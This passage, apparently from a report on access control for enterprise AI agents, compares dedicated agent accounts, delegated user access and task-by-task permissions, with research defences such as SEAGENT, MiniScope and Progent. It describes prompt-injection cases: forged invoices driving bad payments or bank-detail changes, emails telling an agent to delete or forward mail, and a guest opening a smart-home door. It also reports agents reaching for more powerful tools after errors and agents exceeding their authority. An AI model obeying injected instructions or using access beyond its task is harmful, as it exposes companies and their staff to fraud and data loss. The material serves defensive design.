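Next, the IT department creates a group called "invoice-matching agents" and gives it a role in the accounting system with the agent's 5 permissions. Adding the agent to the existing finance group would have been quicker, but would have given it 20 permissions it doesn't need.

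The department puts membership of the new group into an access package that lasts 180 days and requires the financial controller's approval. It also makes the package incompatible with the one for releasing payments. The sponsor requests the package, the controller approves it, and the agent starts work.

Three months later, suppliers begin to deliver orders in parts, and the agent needs to read old correspondence to understand the bills. According to Microsoft, teams often give an agent broad read access because it is quick, then grant more write access than they intended when the agent's job grows to include fixing the problems it finds, and move on. At the fictional company, the sponsor has to request a second package that covers only the correspondence, and the controller has to approve it. This works if approval takes a day, but if it takes three weeks, the developer will probably find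 an account that already has the access.

After 180 days, the sponsor asks for a renewal. The controller compares the group's permissions with the agent's purpose, reviews the member list, and checks that the blueprint still has no inherited permissions. Companies can also schedule separate access reviews. According to *Agent Default Inactivity Policy*, another documentation change log, a reviewer can now reject a whole package, and the agent loses everything it received through that package when the review ends.

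When the company replaces the agent, the sponsor disables it the same day and the owner later deletes it permanently. Someone also has to delete the mailbox account by hand, because an agent's user account stays in the directory after the agent is gone, according to Microsoft's June 2026 FAQ. Nobody can sign in with the account, but the directory doesn't show it as disabled or deleted, so a later reviewer could mistake it for an active one.

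Companies also forget about agents. Microsoft warns that inactive agents can keep their access long after they are needed. *Microsoft Entra Agent ID* describes a preview policy that warns owners when an agent has been inactive for 60 days, disables the agent after 90 days and deletes it after 455. An administrator has to turn the policy on, and it would also disable an agent that runs only at the end of each year.

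An agent's own account is only a limited help to investigators. In the June 2026 answers, Microsoft says that its audit logs don't distinguish agent identities from other accounts by default, a fault it also finds with traditional application accounts. An investigator has to copy the account's ID from the log and look it up, but because the ID belongs to a single agent, the lookup identifies that agent.

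### Agents that join groups by accident

An administrator chose the members of the invoice agents' group by hand. Many companies also use dynamic groups, which automatically include any account that matches a rule, such as being a user in the Finance department.

Microsoft has changed what it says about whether agents can end up in these groups. In June 2026, it said dynamic rules "don't support targeting an agent's user account" and recommended choosing members by hand. A reader could easily have concluded that these groups can't include agents.

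By August, Microsoft had clarified in its documentation that the rules do evaluate agent user accounts and can add those that match. Merill Fernando's *Microsoft Entra agent users can join your dynamic groups* (2026) confirms this with a test. Fernando created an agent user account, and it matched a common rule that admits all users of the type "Member". Entra uses that type to separate members from guests, and it doesn't indicate whether an account belongs to a person. Companies should therefore disregard the June answer.

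This could happen at the fictional company even if it followed its whole process correctly. Suppose someone enters "Finance" as the department on the invoice agent's mailbox account so that it appears in the right part of the address book. If the finance group admits everyone in that department, the account joins automatically and may gain all 25 of the group's permissions without anyone requesting or approving the access.

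The finance group's sign-in rules might not apply to the agent either. *Microsoft Entra Agent ID* clarifies that sign-in policies aimed at users, including those in particular groups, don't cover agent user accounts. The agent would get the group's access without the checks that human members have to pass.

Every agent user account has a blueprint ID, so administrators can prevent this by adding a condition to each broad rule that admits only accounts without one. In Fernando's test, this excluded the agent while keeping the person in the group. The condition has to compare the ID with "null", because a version that compared it with an empty piece of text matched nobody and would have emptied the group. A company can also reduce the risk by creating agent user accounts only where a system requires them, because the main agent identity can't join dynamic groups.

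### Roles that outgrow the work

Microsoft recommends designing agents' roles around discrete tasks, "not teams or org charts". Its example tasks are as small as creating a draft ticket, and it suggests using different roles for reading and writing. This departs from the traditional practice of basing roles on jobs, which could lead an organisation to create one group for all of the finance department's agents.

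Suppose a finance team has four agents that do different work, and each needs 5 permissions that the others don't. One group for the whole team would hold 20 permissions, so each agent would have 15 it didn't need. Four groups, one per task, would remove this excess, but the company would then have four groups to review. A company with 200 such tasks would have 200 groups, and its reviewers might well stop reading them.

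Smaller groups also don't help with a general-purpose agent that does all four jobs. It needs all 20 permissions over a month, though never more than 5 at once. Companies accepted this compromise for people because, according to *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026), nobody could set up a person's access anew for every task.

Roles also tend to accumulate permissions. Parkinson and colleagues cite two figures for excess access, 1% for cloud accounts and 99.8% for GitHub workflows. Both figures match their sources, but neither directly measures how stale roles become.

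The 1% figure comes from a blog post by Microsoft (2023), which took it from Microsoft's *2023 State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report* (2023). The report draws on more than 500 assessments of companies' cloud systems. The figure mostly reflects idle accounts and super-user accounts. Over 60% of the accounts had used none of their permissions in the previous 90 days, and more than half had access to everything. The large cloud services offered over 40,000 permissions between them, so an administrator who had them all and used 400 would be using only 1%.

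Microsoft was also selling a product to fix the problem. A year later, its *2024 State of Multicloud Security Report* (2024) gave a similar result: accounts used 2% of their permissions, and half of all permissions were high-risk.

The GitHub figure reflects a default setting. In *Characterizing the Security of Github CI Workflows*, Koishybayev, Nahapetyan and colleagues (2022) found that nearly all the workflows they analysed, which are scripts that test and publish code, could change the code in their repository when they only needed to read it. GitHub gave every workflow this access by default, and almost nobody removed it. GitLab, a competitor, didn't give write access by default to projects it hosted. Whoever sets up a company's first group for agents is also choosing a default, and should expect it to last.

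A newer study comes closer to measuring stale roles. The security company Cyera and Oso, which sells authorisation software, examined 2.4 million users and 3.6 billion permissions over 90 days. Cyera's *96% of Enterprise Permissions Go Unused* (2026) reports that only 4% of workers did anything in most applications, and that those who did used 17% of their permissions. If workers held similar numbers of permissions, more than 99% would have gone unused, because 17% of 4% is less than 1%. The 96% in the title therefore appears to describe idle workers more than unused permissions.

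The 17% is more informative because it covers active users of the application. Oso's *Least Privilege Research Report 2026* (2026) explains that a permission counted as used if the person exercised it even once in 90 days, on even one record. Even by that standard, active workers left 83% of their permissions unused. Cyera attributes this largely to static profiles, bundles of permissions that companies set up once, expand over the years and never trim. These profiles controlled more than 80% of access.

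These figures all cover people and ordinary software, and some of the unused permissions were probably necessary. An accountant who closes the books every December, for example, won't use that permission between April and June. Even so, the studies consistently find that companies grant too much access and seldom take it back.

Expiry dates and inactivity policies work well for idle accounts, which make up much of the problem. They do less to remove unused permissions from accounts that people or agents use every day. When a package comes up for renewal, the sponsor mainly has to decide whether the agent still needs it. If the agent is working well, the sponsor renews the package, and the agent keeps every permission in it for another 180 days, including any it doesn't use.

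The company can do better by checking which permissions the agent has used. A separate account makes this fairly easy, because its log contains only that agent's activity. If the invoice agent hasn't read any supplier's details in six months, the reviewer can remove that permission from the group and see whether anything breaks.

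## The case for limiting an agent to its user's permissions

An AI agent with its own account and a short list of permissions can still do things for users that they aren't allowed to do themselves. Delegated access prevents this by limiting the agent to the permissions of the person it serves. If an accounts clerk can't open the payroll, an agent working for the clerk can't either.

The company therefore gives nobody new powers when it introduces the agent. The clerk could already do by hand, though more slowly, anything they can do through the agent. Microsoft gives the example of an agent that schedules meetings for an employee named Alice. Once Alice consents, the agent can manage her calendar, but nobody else's.

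Limiting an agent to its user's permissions also keeps existing access rules working. Suppose the fictional company has 1,000 employees and an assistant that searches documents for them. Managers have already decided who may open which folder, so a clerk in Lisbon sees only the Lisbon invoices. With delegated access, the document system applies those rules to the assistant too. If the clerk moves to sales, an administrator changes the clerk's role once, and the assistant's access on the clerk's behalf also changes. An assistant with its own account would need access to every folder that any employee might ask about, and its developers would have to rebuild all the managers' decisions inside it. Mohammadi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation and Benchmarking of LLM Agents*, list role-based access to data among the business needs that agent research often overlooks.

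Limiting an agent to its user's permissions also keeps a named person answerable for what it does. A company can't discipline an agent, so it helps to have a person it can ask what the agent was supposed to be doing. Payments and health records also require non-repudiation, which is evidence strong enough that a person can't credibly deny having authorised an action.

### From sign-in to the accounting system

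Delegation usually relies on OAuth, a standard for issuing tokens with limited permissions, and OpenID Connect, which builds on OAuth to sign people in. Booth and colleagues note that MCP, the protocol that connects agents to tools, uses OAuth as its main way of authorising them. If a clerk asks the invoice agent to process an invoice, delegation works like this:

1. The clerk signs in to the company's identity service. The agent learns who the clerk is but never receives the password.
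2. The agent's software requests particular permissions, such as reading invoices and creating draft payments. The clerk accepts or refuses them. For some permissions, an administrator can consent on behalf of all staff.
3. The identity service issues a token that contains the clerk's identity, the agent's identity, the permissions granted, the system the token is for and an expiry time. In one standard format, the clerk appears under "sub", for subject, and the agent under "act", for actor.
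4. The agent sends the token to the accounting system with a request to draft a payment of €1,200.
5. The accounting system verifies that the token is genuine, current and meant for it. It then checks that the token covers draft payments and that the clerk may create them. If so, it creates the draft and logs both identities.

Developers can easily leave out the last step's check on the clerk's own permissions. The token records what the clerk agreed to let the agent do, which may be more than the clerk is allowed to do. A Lisbon clerk could consent to "read invoices" without having access to Madrid's invoices, so the accounting system still has to look up the clerk's permissions.

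Giving the agent the clerk's password is quicker, but it also gives the agent all 25 of the clerk's permissions. The log then doesn't clearly show which of them took an action, and the clerk can stop the agent only by changing the password. People commonly share both personal and work credentials with agents, according to NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 blog post that draws on public comments about agent identity.

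A long-lived token with full access has similar problems, and anyone who steals it can use it. As one defence, NIST suggests tying the token to a secret key, so that a stolen copy is useless without the key. NIST (2026) finalised its guidelines on protecting tokens in September.

An agent that runs inside a person's own computer account, as coding assistants often do, can't exceed that person's permissions. This looks more like delegation, but other systems can't tell the agent from the person, and nobody has chosen which of the person's permissions the agent should get. NIST recommends confining such agents to a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer where they can run commands without reaching the rest of it.

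Even a properly delegated agent can end up with a password. MCP lets an agent ask its user for more information during a task, and the user might type in a password. The protocol warns developers not to use this feature to request sensitive information.

### Users with too much access, and agents with no user

The user's permissions are a poor limit when the user has far more access than the task needs. The invoice agent would have 20 more permissions than it needs if it had all of the clerk's, and 295 more if it had an administrator's. An agent at Amazon Web Services, for example, inherited an engineer's broad role.

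Oso's figures on active workers showed that many people never use most of their access. A clerk may have forgotten that they can export the ledger, but an agent looking for a way to finish its task could find that permission. Microsoft seems to recognise that delegation is a weak limit on an agent whose user has broad access, because it blocks agents from a permission that would let them access the company directory as the signed-in user.

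Existing rules also assume that people look at records one at a time. Booth and colleagues ask how a company should judge the sensitivity of data an agent has combined, and whether the user may see the result. Suppose a manager can see the staff directory and total salaries by department. An agent asked for a summary of staffing costs might point out that one department has a single employee, which reveals that person's salary. The manager could have worked this out, but an agent can do it for every small department in seconds.

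The log is also limited evidence of who is responsible. A token naming both the clerk and the agent shows that the clerk authorised the agent, but not that the clerk understood or wanted a particular action. If a forged invoice tricks the agent into drafting a bad payment, the clerk is answerable for something they may never have seen.

It is not obvious how delegation should work for agents that run unattended. When an invoice arrives at two in the morning, no clerk is signed in. The company could let the agent keep renewing a token from the clerk's last session, but this gives the agent standing privilege in the clerk's name, even when the clerk is not working. If the clerk leaves the company, the agent either stops working or, worse, continues with a former employee's access.

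Developers may then turn to whatever service account already works. In *An AI Agent Is Not a Service Account*, Bradshaw (2026) describes a hypothetical procurement agent that runs unattended on an account with broad permissions. It places orders beyond its authority and renews contracts at outdated prices. It also changes suppliers' bank details while trying to fix data, and the finance system approves the changes automatically. The example illustrates that delegation helps little when an agent has no user to delegate permissions to it.

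### The confused deputy

Long before AI agents, people and software were getting access they were not entitled to by going through programs that had it. A program misused in this way is called a confused deputy. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Android phones, in which an app without permission to see the phone's location gets the location through the system settings app, which has that permission.

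Suppose the finance director connects the invoice agent to the accounting system with the director's own token, then lets the whole department use it. A junior clerk, who isn't allowed to see payments to the company's lawyers, asks for last month's ten largest payments. The chat system checks that the clerk may use the agent, and the accounting system checks that the director may see every payment. The agent then gives the clerk a list that includes the lawyers' fees.

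Both checks worked correctly, and the clerk may not have meant any harm, but neither system checked whether the clerk was allowed to see those payments. If the director's token also lets the agent edit records, the clerk could change records that only the director should be able to change.

Delegation solves the problem by having the agent use the junior clerk's token for the clerk's requests, so the accounting system leaves the lawyers' fees off the list. The company could instead instruct the agent to withhold confidential payments, but that limit would depend on the model following the instruction. A gateway that checks who may use the director's connection would have to either refuse the clerk altogether or let the clerk use all of the director's access.

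The agent also needs a separate memory for each user. Otherwise it could repeat to the clerk what it told the director, without the accounting system checking the clerk's permissions.

Infosys' *Enterprise AI identity and access architecture* notes that one agent may act for several people within a single task. In a group chat, for example, the director might ask a question when the clerk can also read the reply. The director's permissions are too broad for that reply, so the safest approach is to include only what everyone in the chat is allowed to see.

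### Agents that call other agents

The same problem arises when agents pass work to each other. Suppose the invoice agent can ask a supplier records agent to look up an address. The records agent has its own account with 8 permissions, including one to edit bank details. A forged invoice tricks the invoice agent into asking the records agent to change a supplier's bank details. The invoice agent couldn't make the change itself, but the records agent can, and the request comes from an agent it normally works with.

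Passing along the clerk's identity isn't enough, because the clerk belongs to the finance group and may edit bank details. The records agent also needs to receive the limits on the invoice agent. Each agent in a chain should be able to pass on some or all of the access it received, but never more:

access at the end of a chain = user's permissions ∩ first agent's limit ∩ second agent's limit ∩ …

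The clerk has 25 permissions, and the invoice agent has 5 of them. The only permission the records agent shares with both is reading supplier details, so it can look up the address but can't change the bank account.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *Human-Anchored Intent-Bound Delegation for AI Agents*, a response to NIST, proposes chains of this kind that start from a person and narrow at each step. Standards for these chains are still unsettled. The OpenID Foundation (2026) points out that two agents on the same model can behave very differently if their instructions differ, but no standard identifier records the difference. An attacker may therefore be able to reuse a trusted agent's identity in a setting where it shouldn't be trusted.

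In *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, Flanagan (2026) reports that identifying agents was a recurring theme at the San Francisco meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards. Flanagan also asks what identifying an agent means for the people it acts for. A token that names the clerk is useful inside the company, but the clerk might not want every outside service to get their name.

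### SEAGENT

Ji and colleagues built SEAGENT, a system that controls agents by tracking how requests and information move between them. They count any action beyond the minimum needed for the user's request as privilege escalation. An agent can therefore escalate without exceeding its user's permissions, for example by drafting a payment when the clerk asked only for a summary.

In one of their tests, an agent controlled a smart home for an owner and a guest, and only the owner was allowed to open the front door. When the researchers added the guest's instructions to the owner's request, those instructions could often still get the agent to open the door, even though its model had been trained to resist such attacks. Delegated access alone wouldn't have helped, because the agent was working for the owner, who was allowed to open the door.

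The minimum set is seldom known in advance, so SEAGENT approximates it with rules. Someone first labels every agent, tool and database with attributes relevant to security. SEAGENT then records the path of each request, including messages between agents and relevant context from earlier exchanges. Its rules specify which paths to allow, block or refer to the user. At the fictional company, a rule might block any path from a supplier's email to the tool for editing bank details, whereas an ordinary permission check would cover only the final call to that tool.

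These rules are a form of mandatory access control, which neither users nor agents can override. They also don't depend on a language model's judgement, so an attacker can't use a persuasive prompt to stop SEAGENT from applying them.

Ji and colleagues tested SEAGENT on two sets of simulated attacks, InjecAgent and AgentDojo. No attack succeeded, including those that used confused deputies, untrusted agents or poisoned databases. On ordinary tasks, agents with SEAGENT succeeded about as often as agents with no protection. In tests with several agents, SEAGENT raised the success rate by up to 10.7% and cut the text the models processed by more than 38%.

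The false positive rate, the share of legitimate work that a defence stops, was "very low" in most scenarios. IsolateGPT, an earlier defence that isolates each tool and uses a language model to plan the work, had a false positive rate of up to 20% on tasks with several tools and reduced task success by up to 34%. At a 20% rate, a defence would wrongly stop about 2,000 of the invoice agent's 10,000 invoices a year, and the finance department would probably switch it off.

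The zero is impressive but depends on the generous assumptions that tools come from a trusted source and that agents exceed their task only when an attacker prompts them. Yang and colleagues' findings contradict the second assumption, since many of their agents turned to more powerful tools after ordinary errors. A company also has to label everything correctly. If someone marks the suppliers' mailbox as trusted, a rule against untrusted sources won't stop a forged invoice.

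### What NIST is asking

NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) is considering many of these problems in a project on agent identity. In their February 2026 concept paper, Booth and colleagues ask how to handle authority when an agent acts "on behalf of" someone, and how an agent can prove that it may perform a specific action. They also ask how to link an agent's identity to a person's so that human approval is meaningful, and whether access rules can change as an agent gains new tools. The project initially covers agents inside organisations and excludes external agents from untrusted sources.

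The concept paper received more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026). The NCCoE has published a summary of the comments and invites further feedback on a rolling basis, according to its page *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, which uses "SI" ("super intelligence") where the concept paper used "AI".

The August blog post, which draws on the same comments, describes broad agreement between companies and identity vendors. It says each agent should have its own identifier, credentials and permissions, "bound to and by the identity of the user or system" that operates it. This binding makes someone answerable for the agent ("to") and limits what the agent can do ("by"). NIST also says access should narrow as agents pass work along, and warns against relying too heavily on people to approve each new request.

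Limiting an agent to its user's permissions will be harder outside companies. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Cybersecurity, Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI* describes a call for standard ways to bind an agent to the person who authorised it. Websites mostly use bot detection to block automated visitors, so they have no good way to recognise an agent that a customer has legitimately sent.

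### Requiring both permissions

The combined rule gives an agent its own limit and also applies the user's permissions. The system allows an action only if both permit it:

allowed actions = agent's own limit ∩ user's permissions

Suppose a warehouse worker at the fictional company has 3 permissions: to read purchase orders, read delivery records and edit delivery records. The invoice agent has its usual 5. The table shows what the agent could do for three different people.

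| Person asking | Person's permissions | Agent's limit | What the agent may do for them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse worker | 3 | 5 | 2: read purchase orders and delivery records |
| Accounts clerk | 25 | 5 | 5: all of its usual work |
| Administrator | 300 | 5 | 5: all of its usual work |

If the warehouse worker asks the agent for a draft payment, the accounting system refuses because the worker can't create one, although the agent can. If the clerk asks the agent to change supplier 88's bank details, the system refuses because the agent isn't allowed to, so the clerk has to make the change without the agent. If the clerk asks the agent for a draft payment of €1,200 to supplier 88, the system creates it because both have permission.

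The agent's own limit protects the company from users with too much access, and the user's permissions prevent the agent from becoming a confused deputy. A forged invoice could still lead the agent to draft a bad payment, because both limits allow it to draft payments.

At night, there are no user's permissions to check, so only the agent's own limit applies. The company could reduce that limit overnight so that the agent can use its 4 reading permissions to match invoices with orders and deliveries, but can't draft payments until a clerk signs in.

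## The case for setting permissions task by task

At night, the invoice agent has no signed-in user whose permissions could limit it, but it still has a task. To match one invoice from supplier 88, it needs to read that invoice, one purchase order and one delivery record, and perhaps to draft one payment. Its group's permissions let it do these things for every supplier at any hour. People who favour setting permissions task by task see this extra access as an avoidable risk. When a task starts, they would work out what access it needs, grant only that, and withdraw it when the task ends.

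Assigning permissions by role was a compromise for people, but Halil Burak Noyan argues in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* that companies no longer have to accept that compromise for agents. An agent's task often arrives as text, and software can read the text and choose permissions in less than a second. Noyan writes that an agent is easier to govern than an employee in this one respect.

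Cloudflare's *The Agent Access Model* similarly contrasts people, for whom least privilege is often a policy that managers review every quarter, with agents, which need access "now, for this task, and ideally not one second longer". Cloudflare sells access products, but the contrast is fair. The finance team's general-purpose agent, for example, always has at least 15 permissions that its current task doesn't need.

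### Just-in-time elevation

Many companies already use just-in-time elevation to give human administrators extra access for one piece of work at a time. Suppose the invoice agent finds that a supplier has billed for half an order and wants to read the old correspondence:

1. The agent asks the company's access service for permission to read the correspondence with supplier 88.
2. The service applies a rule to the request. Depending on the role involved or how sensitive the access is, it approves the request automatically, asks a person or refuses.
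3. If the answer is yes, the service issues a token that covers only that correspondence and expires after 15 minutes.
4. The agent reads the letters. The token expires on time, whether or not the agent has finished.

If this happens 20 times a month, the agent can read correspondence for 5 hours out of about 720, or 0.7% of the time. Someone who steals its credentials at a random moment probably won't be able to use them to read the correspondence.

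Just-in-time elevation protects less well against prompt injection. If one of the letters contains a hidden instruction, the agent reads it during the 15 minutes it has extra access. A short time limit therefore helps mainly against theft and forgotten permissions.

AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP03 Implement least privilege with dynamic boundaries* recommends credentials that expire automatically and limits that tighten when an agent handles sensitive data. Expiry is useful even where a system checks every action. *CreepScope* (2026) points out that authorising each action correctly is different from keeping access minimal over its whole life. A system could be right to approve every request to read the letters and still leave the agent able to read them next week.

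Existing services also limit how short the access can be. Parkinson and colleagues note that GitHub can issue a token that covers only named repositories and permissions and expires after an hour. To end access sooner, a company needs a way to cancel the token or a program that sits between the agent and GitHub.

When permissions are set task by task, someone or something still has to decide what to grant. A person may get requests so often that they approve them without reading. A fixed rule usually goes by the agent's role, the coarse measure that task-by-task permissions were supposed to replace. Noyan criticises current just-in-time tools for granting what someone requests without working out what the task needs.

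### Predicting permissions from the task's description

The system that Noyan proposed in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* grants a permission only if three checks allow it:

- The role ceiling is a fixed list of the permissions that agents in a department may ever have.
- The classifier is a model that reads the task's description and predicts which permissions the task needs.
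- The forbidden combinations are rules that remove a permission when it would be dangerous alongside another, such as sending web requests while able to read the company database.

Noyan tested the system in September 2026 using 600 synthetic prompts, each describing a task at an imaginary company with six departments. Each prompt had a label listing the fewest permissions, out of 15, that the task needed. Noyan trained the classifier, RoBERTa-large, on 500 prompts and tested it on the other 100. RoBERTa-large is a language model small enough for a company to run on its own computers, and training took about 14 minutes on one graphics processor.

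For each permission, the classifier gives its confidence that the task needs it. In the setting Noyan recommends, a high-risk permission requires a confidence of 0.8, a medium-risk one 0.6 and a low-risk one 0.4. When confidence is moderate, the system therefore tends to refuse high-risk permissions and grant low-risk ones.

Noyan measured exposure by giving each high-risk permission a weight of 3, each medium-risk one 2 and each low-risk one 1. The list has four, eight and three of these respectively, so an agent with everything has an exposure of:

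(4 × 3) + (8 × 2) + (3 × 1) = 31

The permissions within the finance department's ceiling add up to 19, so the ceiling removes 12 of the 31 points, or 39%. Suppose a finance task needs permission to read the database, which has a weight of 3, and two medium-risk permissions. The three add up to 7, so a perfect classifier would remove 24 points, or 77%.

If the classifier wrongly withheld the database permission as well, it would remove 27 points, or 87%. Its score would go up even though the task would fail. The exposure figures therefore mean little without the number of tasks that lost a permission they needed:

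| Limits in force | Weighted exposure removed | Tasks that lost a needed permission |
|---|---|---|
| None (all 15 permissions) | 0% | 0% |
| Role ceiling | 27.9% | 2% |
| Classifier | 84.2% | 21% |
| Role ceiling and classifier | 84.4% | 23% |
| Both, plus forbidden combinations | 84.4% | 23% |

The classifier reduced average exposure from 22.35 points under the role ceiling to 4.85, a fall of 78%. The role ceiling is closer to what a careful company would have than giving every agent all 15 permissions, which is an easy baseline to beat. Most of the remaining exposure came from permissions that the tasks needed.

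But about one task in five lost at least one permission it needed. In practice, the agent would either fail at such a task or interrupt someone to ask for more access. With only 100 test prompts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 14% to 30%.

Before the experiments, Noyan set a standard for using the system to enforce permissions at a real company. Fewer than 10% of tasks should lose a needed permission, and precision should be at least 0.90, meaning roughly that nine in ten granted permissions are needed. No version of the system met both conditions. With looser confidence thresholds, 16% of tasks lost a needed permission, and with stricter ones, 27% did. Noyan also tested Claude Haiku 4.5, a much larger general-purpose model, giving it six examples instead of training it. It withheld a needed permission on 11% of tasks but granted an unnecessary one on 42%, compared with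 23% for RoBERTa-large at similar settings.

Better permissions may help more than a better classifier. A quarter of the unnecessary grants were for the database permission, which covers sensitive and harmless records alike, so the classifier could not grant access to only the harmless ones. Noyan also replaced the classifier's decision on external email with a fixed list of allowed cases, which reduced the share of tasks that lost a permission from 21% to 18%.

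The rules against combining certain permissions made no measurable difference while the classifier was working, because it never granted a forbidden pair. When Noyan removed the classifier, the rules cut exposure by 11.5% to 13.6% in three departments but blocked 6% to 31% of those departments' legitimate tasks. The data department was affected most because one rule stops an agent from having access to both uploaded files and web requests. Every department's ceiling includes uploaded files, so the rule removed web requests even from tasks that would never have opened an upload. Noyan suggests blocking the second action only after the agent has taken the first, which would have allowed 56 of the 57 blocked tasks, but hasn't tested this.

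All 600 prompts described legitimate work, so the results don't show how the system would perform under attack. Noyan warns that the classifier will grant too much if an attacker manipulates the task's description. At the fictional company, the risk depends on who writes that description. If the company's software always writes "match invoice 4471", an attacker can't change much. If the software pastes in the supplier's email, the supplier can add that the task includes updating bank details, and the classifier may grant permission to do so. Of the three checks, only the role ceiling is then likely to stop the update.

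### Calculating permissions from the agent's plan

A company can avoid some of this guesswork by setting permissions after the agent has planned its work. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that takes the agent's list of planned tool calls and calculates the smallest set of permissions that covers them. The system asks the user for any permissions the agent lacks, and the user can grant them once, for the session or permanently, or refuse. It then checks every call and keeps the user's real credentials away from the agent.

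The permissions here are OAuth scopes, the bundles of operations that services such as Gmail and Slack let outside software request. MiniScope gives each scope a cost, by default the number of operations it allows, and solves a small optimisation problem:

minimise Σ cost(s) × x(s), so that at least one granted scope covers each planned call

Here x(s) is 1 if the system grants scope s and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the invoice agent can look up a supplier with scope P, which allows 5 operations, or scope Q, which allows 6, but can read an invoice only with Q. Choosing the narrowest scope for each call gives the agent both P and Q, for a total of 11 operations counted across the two scopes. The solver grants only Q, for a total of 6.

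Zhu and colleagues compared this with asking a language model to choose the scopes, using synthetic requests for ten real applications. Commercial models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 found the best answer 70% to 83% of the time, while two open models found it 20% to 34% of the time. The models did worse where scopes overlapped in complicated ways. In Google Calendar, for example, 24 of the 37 operations can be authorised by more than one scope.

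Using the same calculation, Zhu and colleagues found six cases of excess access among the ChatGPT and Claude connectors they examined. ChatGPT's Gmail connector, which the interface described as read-only, requested scopes covering 50 operations when 32 would have been enough. The extra access allowed it to change and delete emails.

MiniScope added only 1% to 6% to the time a request took, but in a simulation of three months of Gmail use, simulated users had to confirm 18% to 60% of requests, depending on how cautious they were.

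Zhu and colleagues did not measure how many attacks MiniScope stops or how many tasks agents complete with it. They reason that ordinary work is unaffected, because the agent gets whatever its plan requires once the user agrees. For attacks, they give the example of an email that tells the agent to reply and then delete the message. The agent adds the deletion to its plan, and MiniScope asks the user for full access to the mailbox. MiniScope has correctly worked out what the plan requires, but the plan now includes the attacker's instruction, so the user has to notice that a simple reply shouldn't require permission to delete. MiniScope also doesn't stop an attack that stays within a scope the user has already granted, such as sending a message to the wrong person.

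A task may also have more than one smallest set of permissions, which *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) says Zhu and colleagues don't discuss. For example, one permission could let the invoice agent read all of supplier 88's letters, and another could let it read this month's letters from every supplier. Either might be enough, and neither contains the other. The system can still choose the one with the lower cost, but the choice depends on how the company sets the costs, which is a judgement about risk.

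### Limiting the details of each action

Even the smallest set of permissions can allow too much. For example, permission to draft a payment doesn't by itself limit the amount. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) found that the agent frameworks it audited limit which tools an agent can use, but don't by default authorise each call.

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system whose rules cover both the tool and the values the agent passes to it. For the invoice agent, one rule could allow a draft payment only if the supplier is number 88 and the amount is at most €1,200. The system blocks any call that no rule allows and returns the reason, so the agent can try another way.

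A language model writes the first set of rules from the user's request, before the agent has read anything from outside. As the agent works, the model proposes changes based on what the agent finds. This is risky, because what it finds may include an injected instruction. Progent therefore uses a solver, a program that can settle logical questions exactly, to compare the actions allowed by the new rules, A(P′), with those allowed by the current ones, A(P):

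- If A(P′) ⊆ A(P), the new rules allow nothing extra, and Progent applies them automatically.
- Otherwise, the new rules would expand the agent's access, and Progent asks for approval.

In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in a particular email. The tasks are to summarise recent emails and post the summary to the user's Slack account. The agent needs new permissions for this, which someone has to approve. When the agent finds the user's Slack name, Progent automatically limits posts to that name. One of the recent emails contains an instruction to forward the inbox to an outsider. Sending email would also need a new permission, which the approver can refuse. The agent can still post the summary.

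Progent reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, a set of simulated attacks, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on another set, ASB. Agents completed about as many ordinary tasks with Progent as without it. A simpler defence removed unneeded tools at the start but did not check the values passed to the rest. On AgentDojo, it let more attacks through and agents completed fewer tasks. This suggests checking the details of an action can improve both security and usefulness.

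Shi and colleagues ran the main tests with every expansion of access approved automatically, to imitate a careless user. This makes the results more impressive, but Progent's formal guarantee that access can't grow without approval means little when approval is automatic. Much of the protection must therefore have come from the language model writing sensible rules. The initial rules, with no later changes, reduced the success rate of attacks on AgentDojo to 2.5%. When a person reviewed the initial rules and every expansion, no attacks succeeded. Only 6% of changes to the rules were expansions, so the reviewer would have had fairly little to do.

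The main tests used GPT-4o, an old model that was easily fooled by injected instructions. Claude Sonnet 4 was harder to fool, and Progent reduced the success rate of attacks on it from 6.8% to 0.5%. The proportional reduction was still large, but a company using a more resistant model has fewer successful attacks to prevent.

Progent can't stop an attack that stays within its rules. If the language model copies the amount from a forged invoice into a rule, the rule permits the payment. To prevent this, *PAuth* proposes attaching to each value a record of where it came from. The accounting system could then check that the amount came from the company's purchase order rather than the invoice. This would catch a false amount on the invoice, but wouldn't help if the purchase order itself were false.

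### A budget for extra access

The systems above decide whether to grant a permission. The elastic least privilege that Parkinson and colleagues proposed in October 2026 also makes extra access cost more the longer an agent keeps it and the more dangerous it becomes. The design has five main parts:

- The baseline is the small set of permissions that the agent always has.
- The envelope is the most access it can get without its owner changing the policy.
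- The ceiling is a set of operations and combinations that it may never have.
- A lease is a time limit on each extra permission. In the authors' example, an agent can keep a reading permission for up to 60 minutes and a writing permission for up to 20.
- The budget is a supply of points that refills slowly. Extra permissions use up points every minute, and if the points run out, the agent loses all its extra access.

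A reading permission might cost 1 point a minute, a writing permission 3, and permission to administer a system 9. The system multiplies these costs by a factor that rises as the agent approaches a forbidden combination:

s = 1/(1 − φ)

Here φ is the share of the combination that the agent already has, counting the permission it is asking for. For the combination of untrusted content, sensitive data and an outside channel, this gives:

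| Risky properties present | φ | Multiplier s |
|---|---|---|
| One of three | 1/3 | 1/(1 − 1/3) = 1.5 |
| Two of three | 2/3 | 1/(1 − 2/3) = 3 |
| All three | 1 | None, because the system refuses the request |

The invoice agent reads strangers' emails, so it already has one of the three properties. An extra permission to read ordinary delivery schedules would use 1.5 points a minute, or 90 an hour. Permission to read confidential contracts would add a second property and use 3 points a minute, or 180 an hour. The multiplier applies to all the agent's extra permissions, so access to the contracts would also double the points used for the delivery schedules. This gives the agent a reason to give up one permission before it asks for the other.

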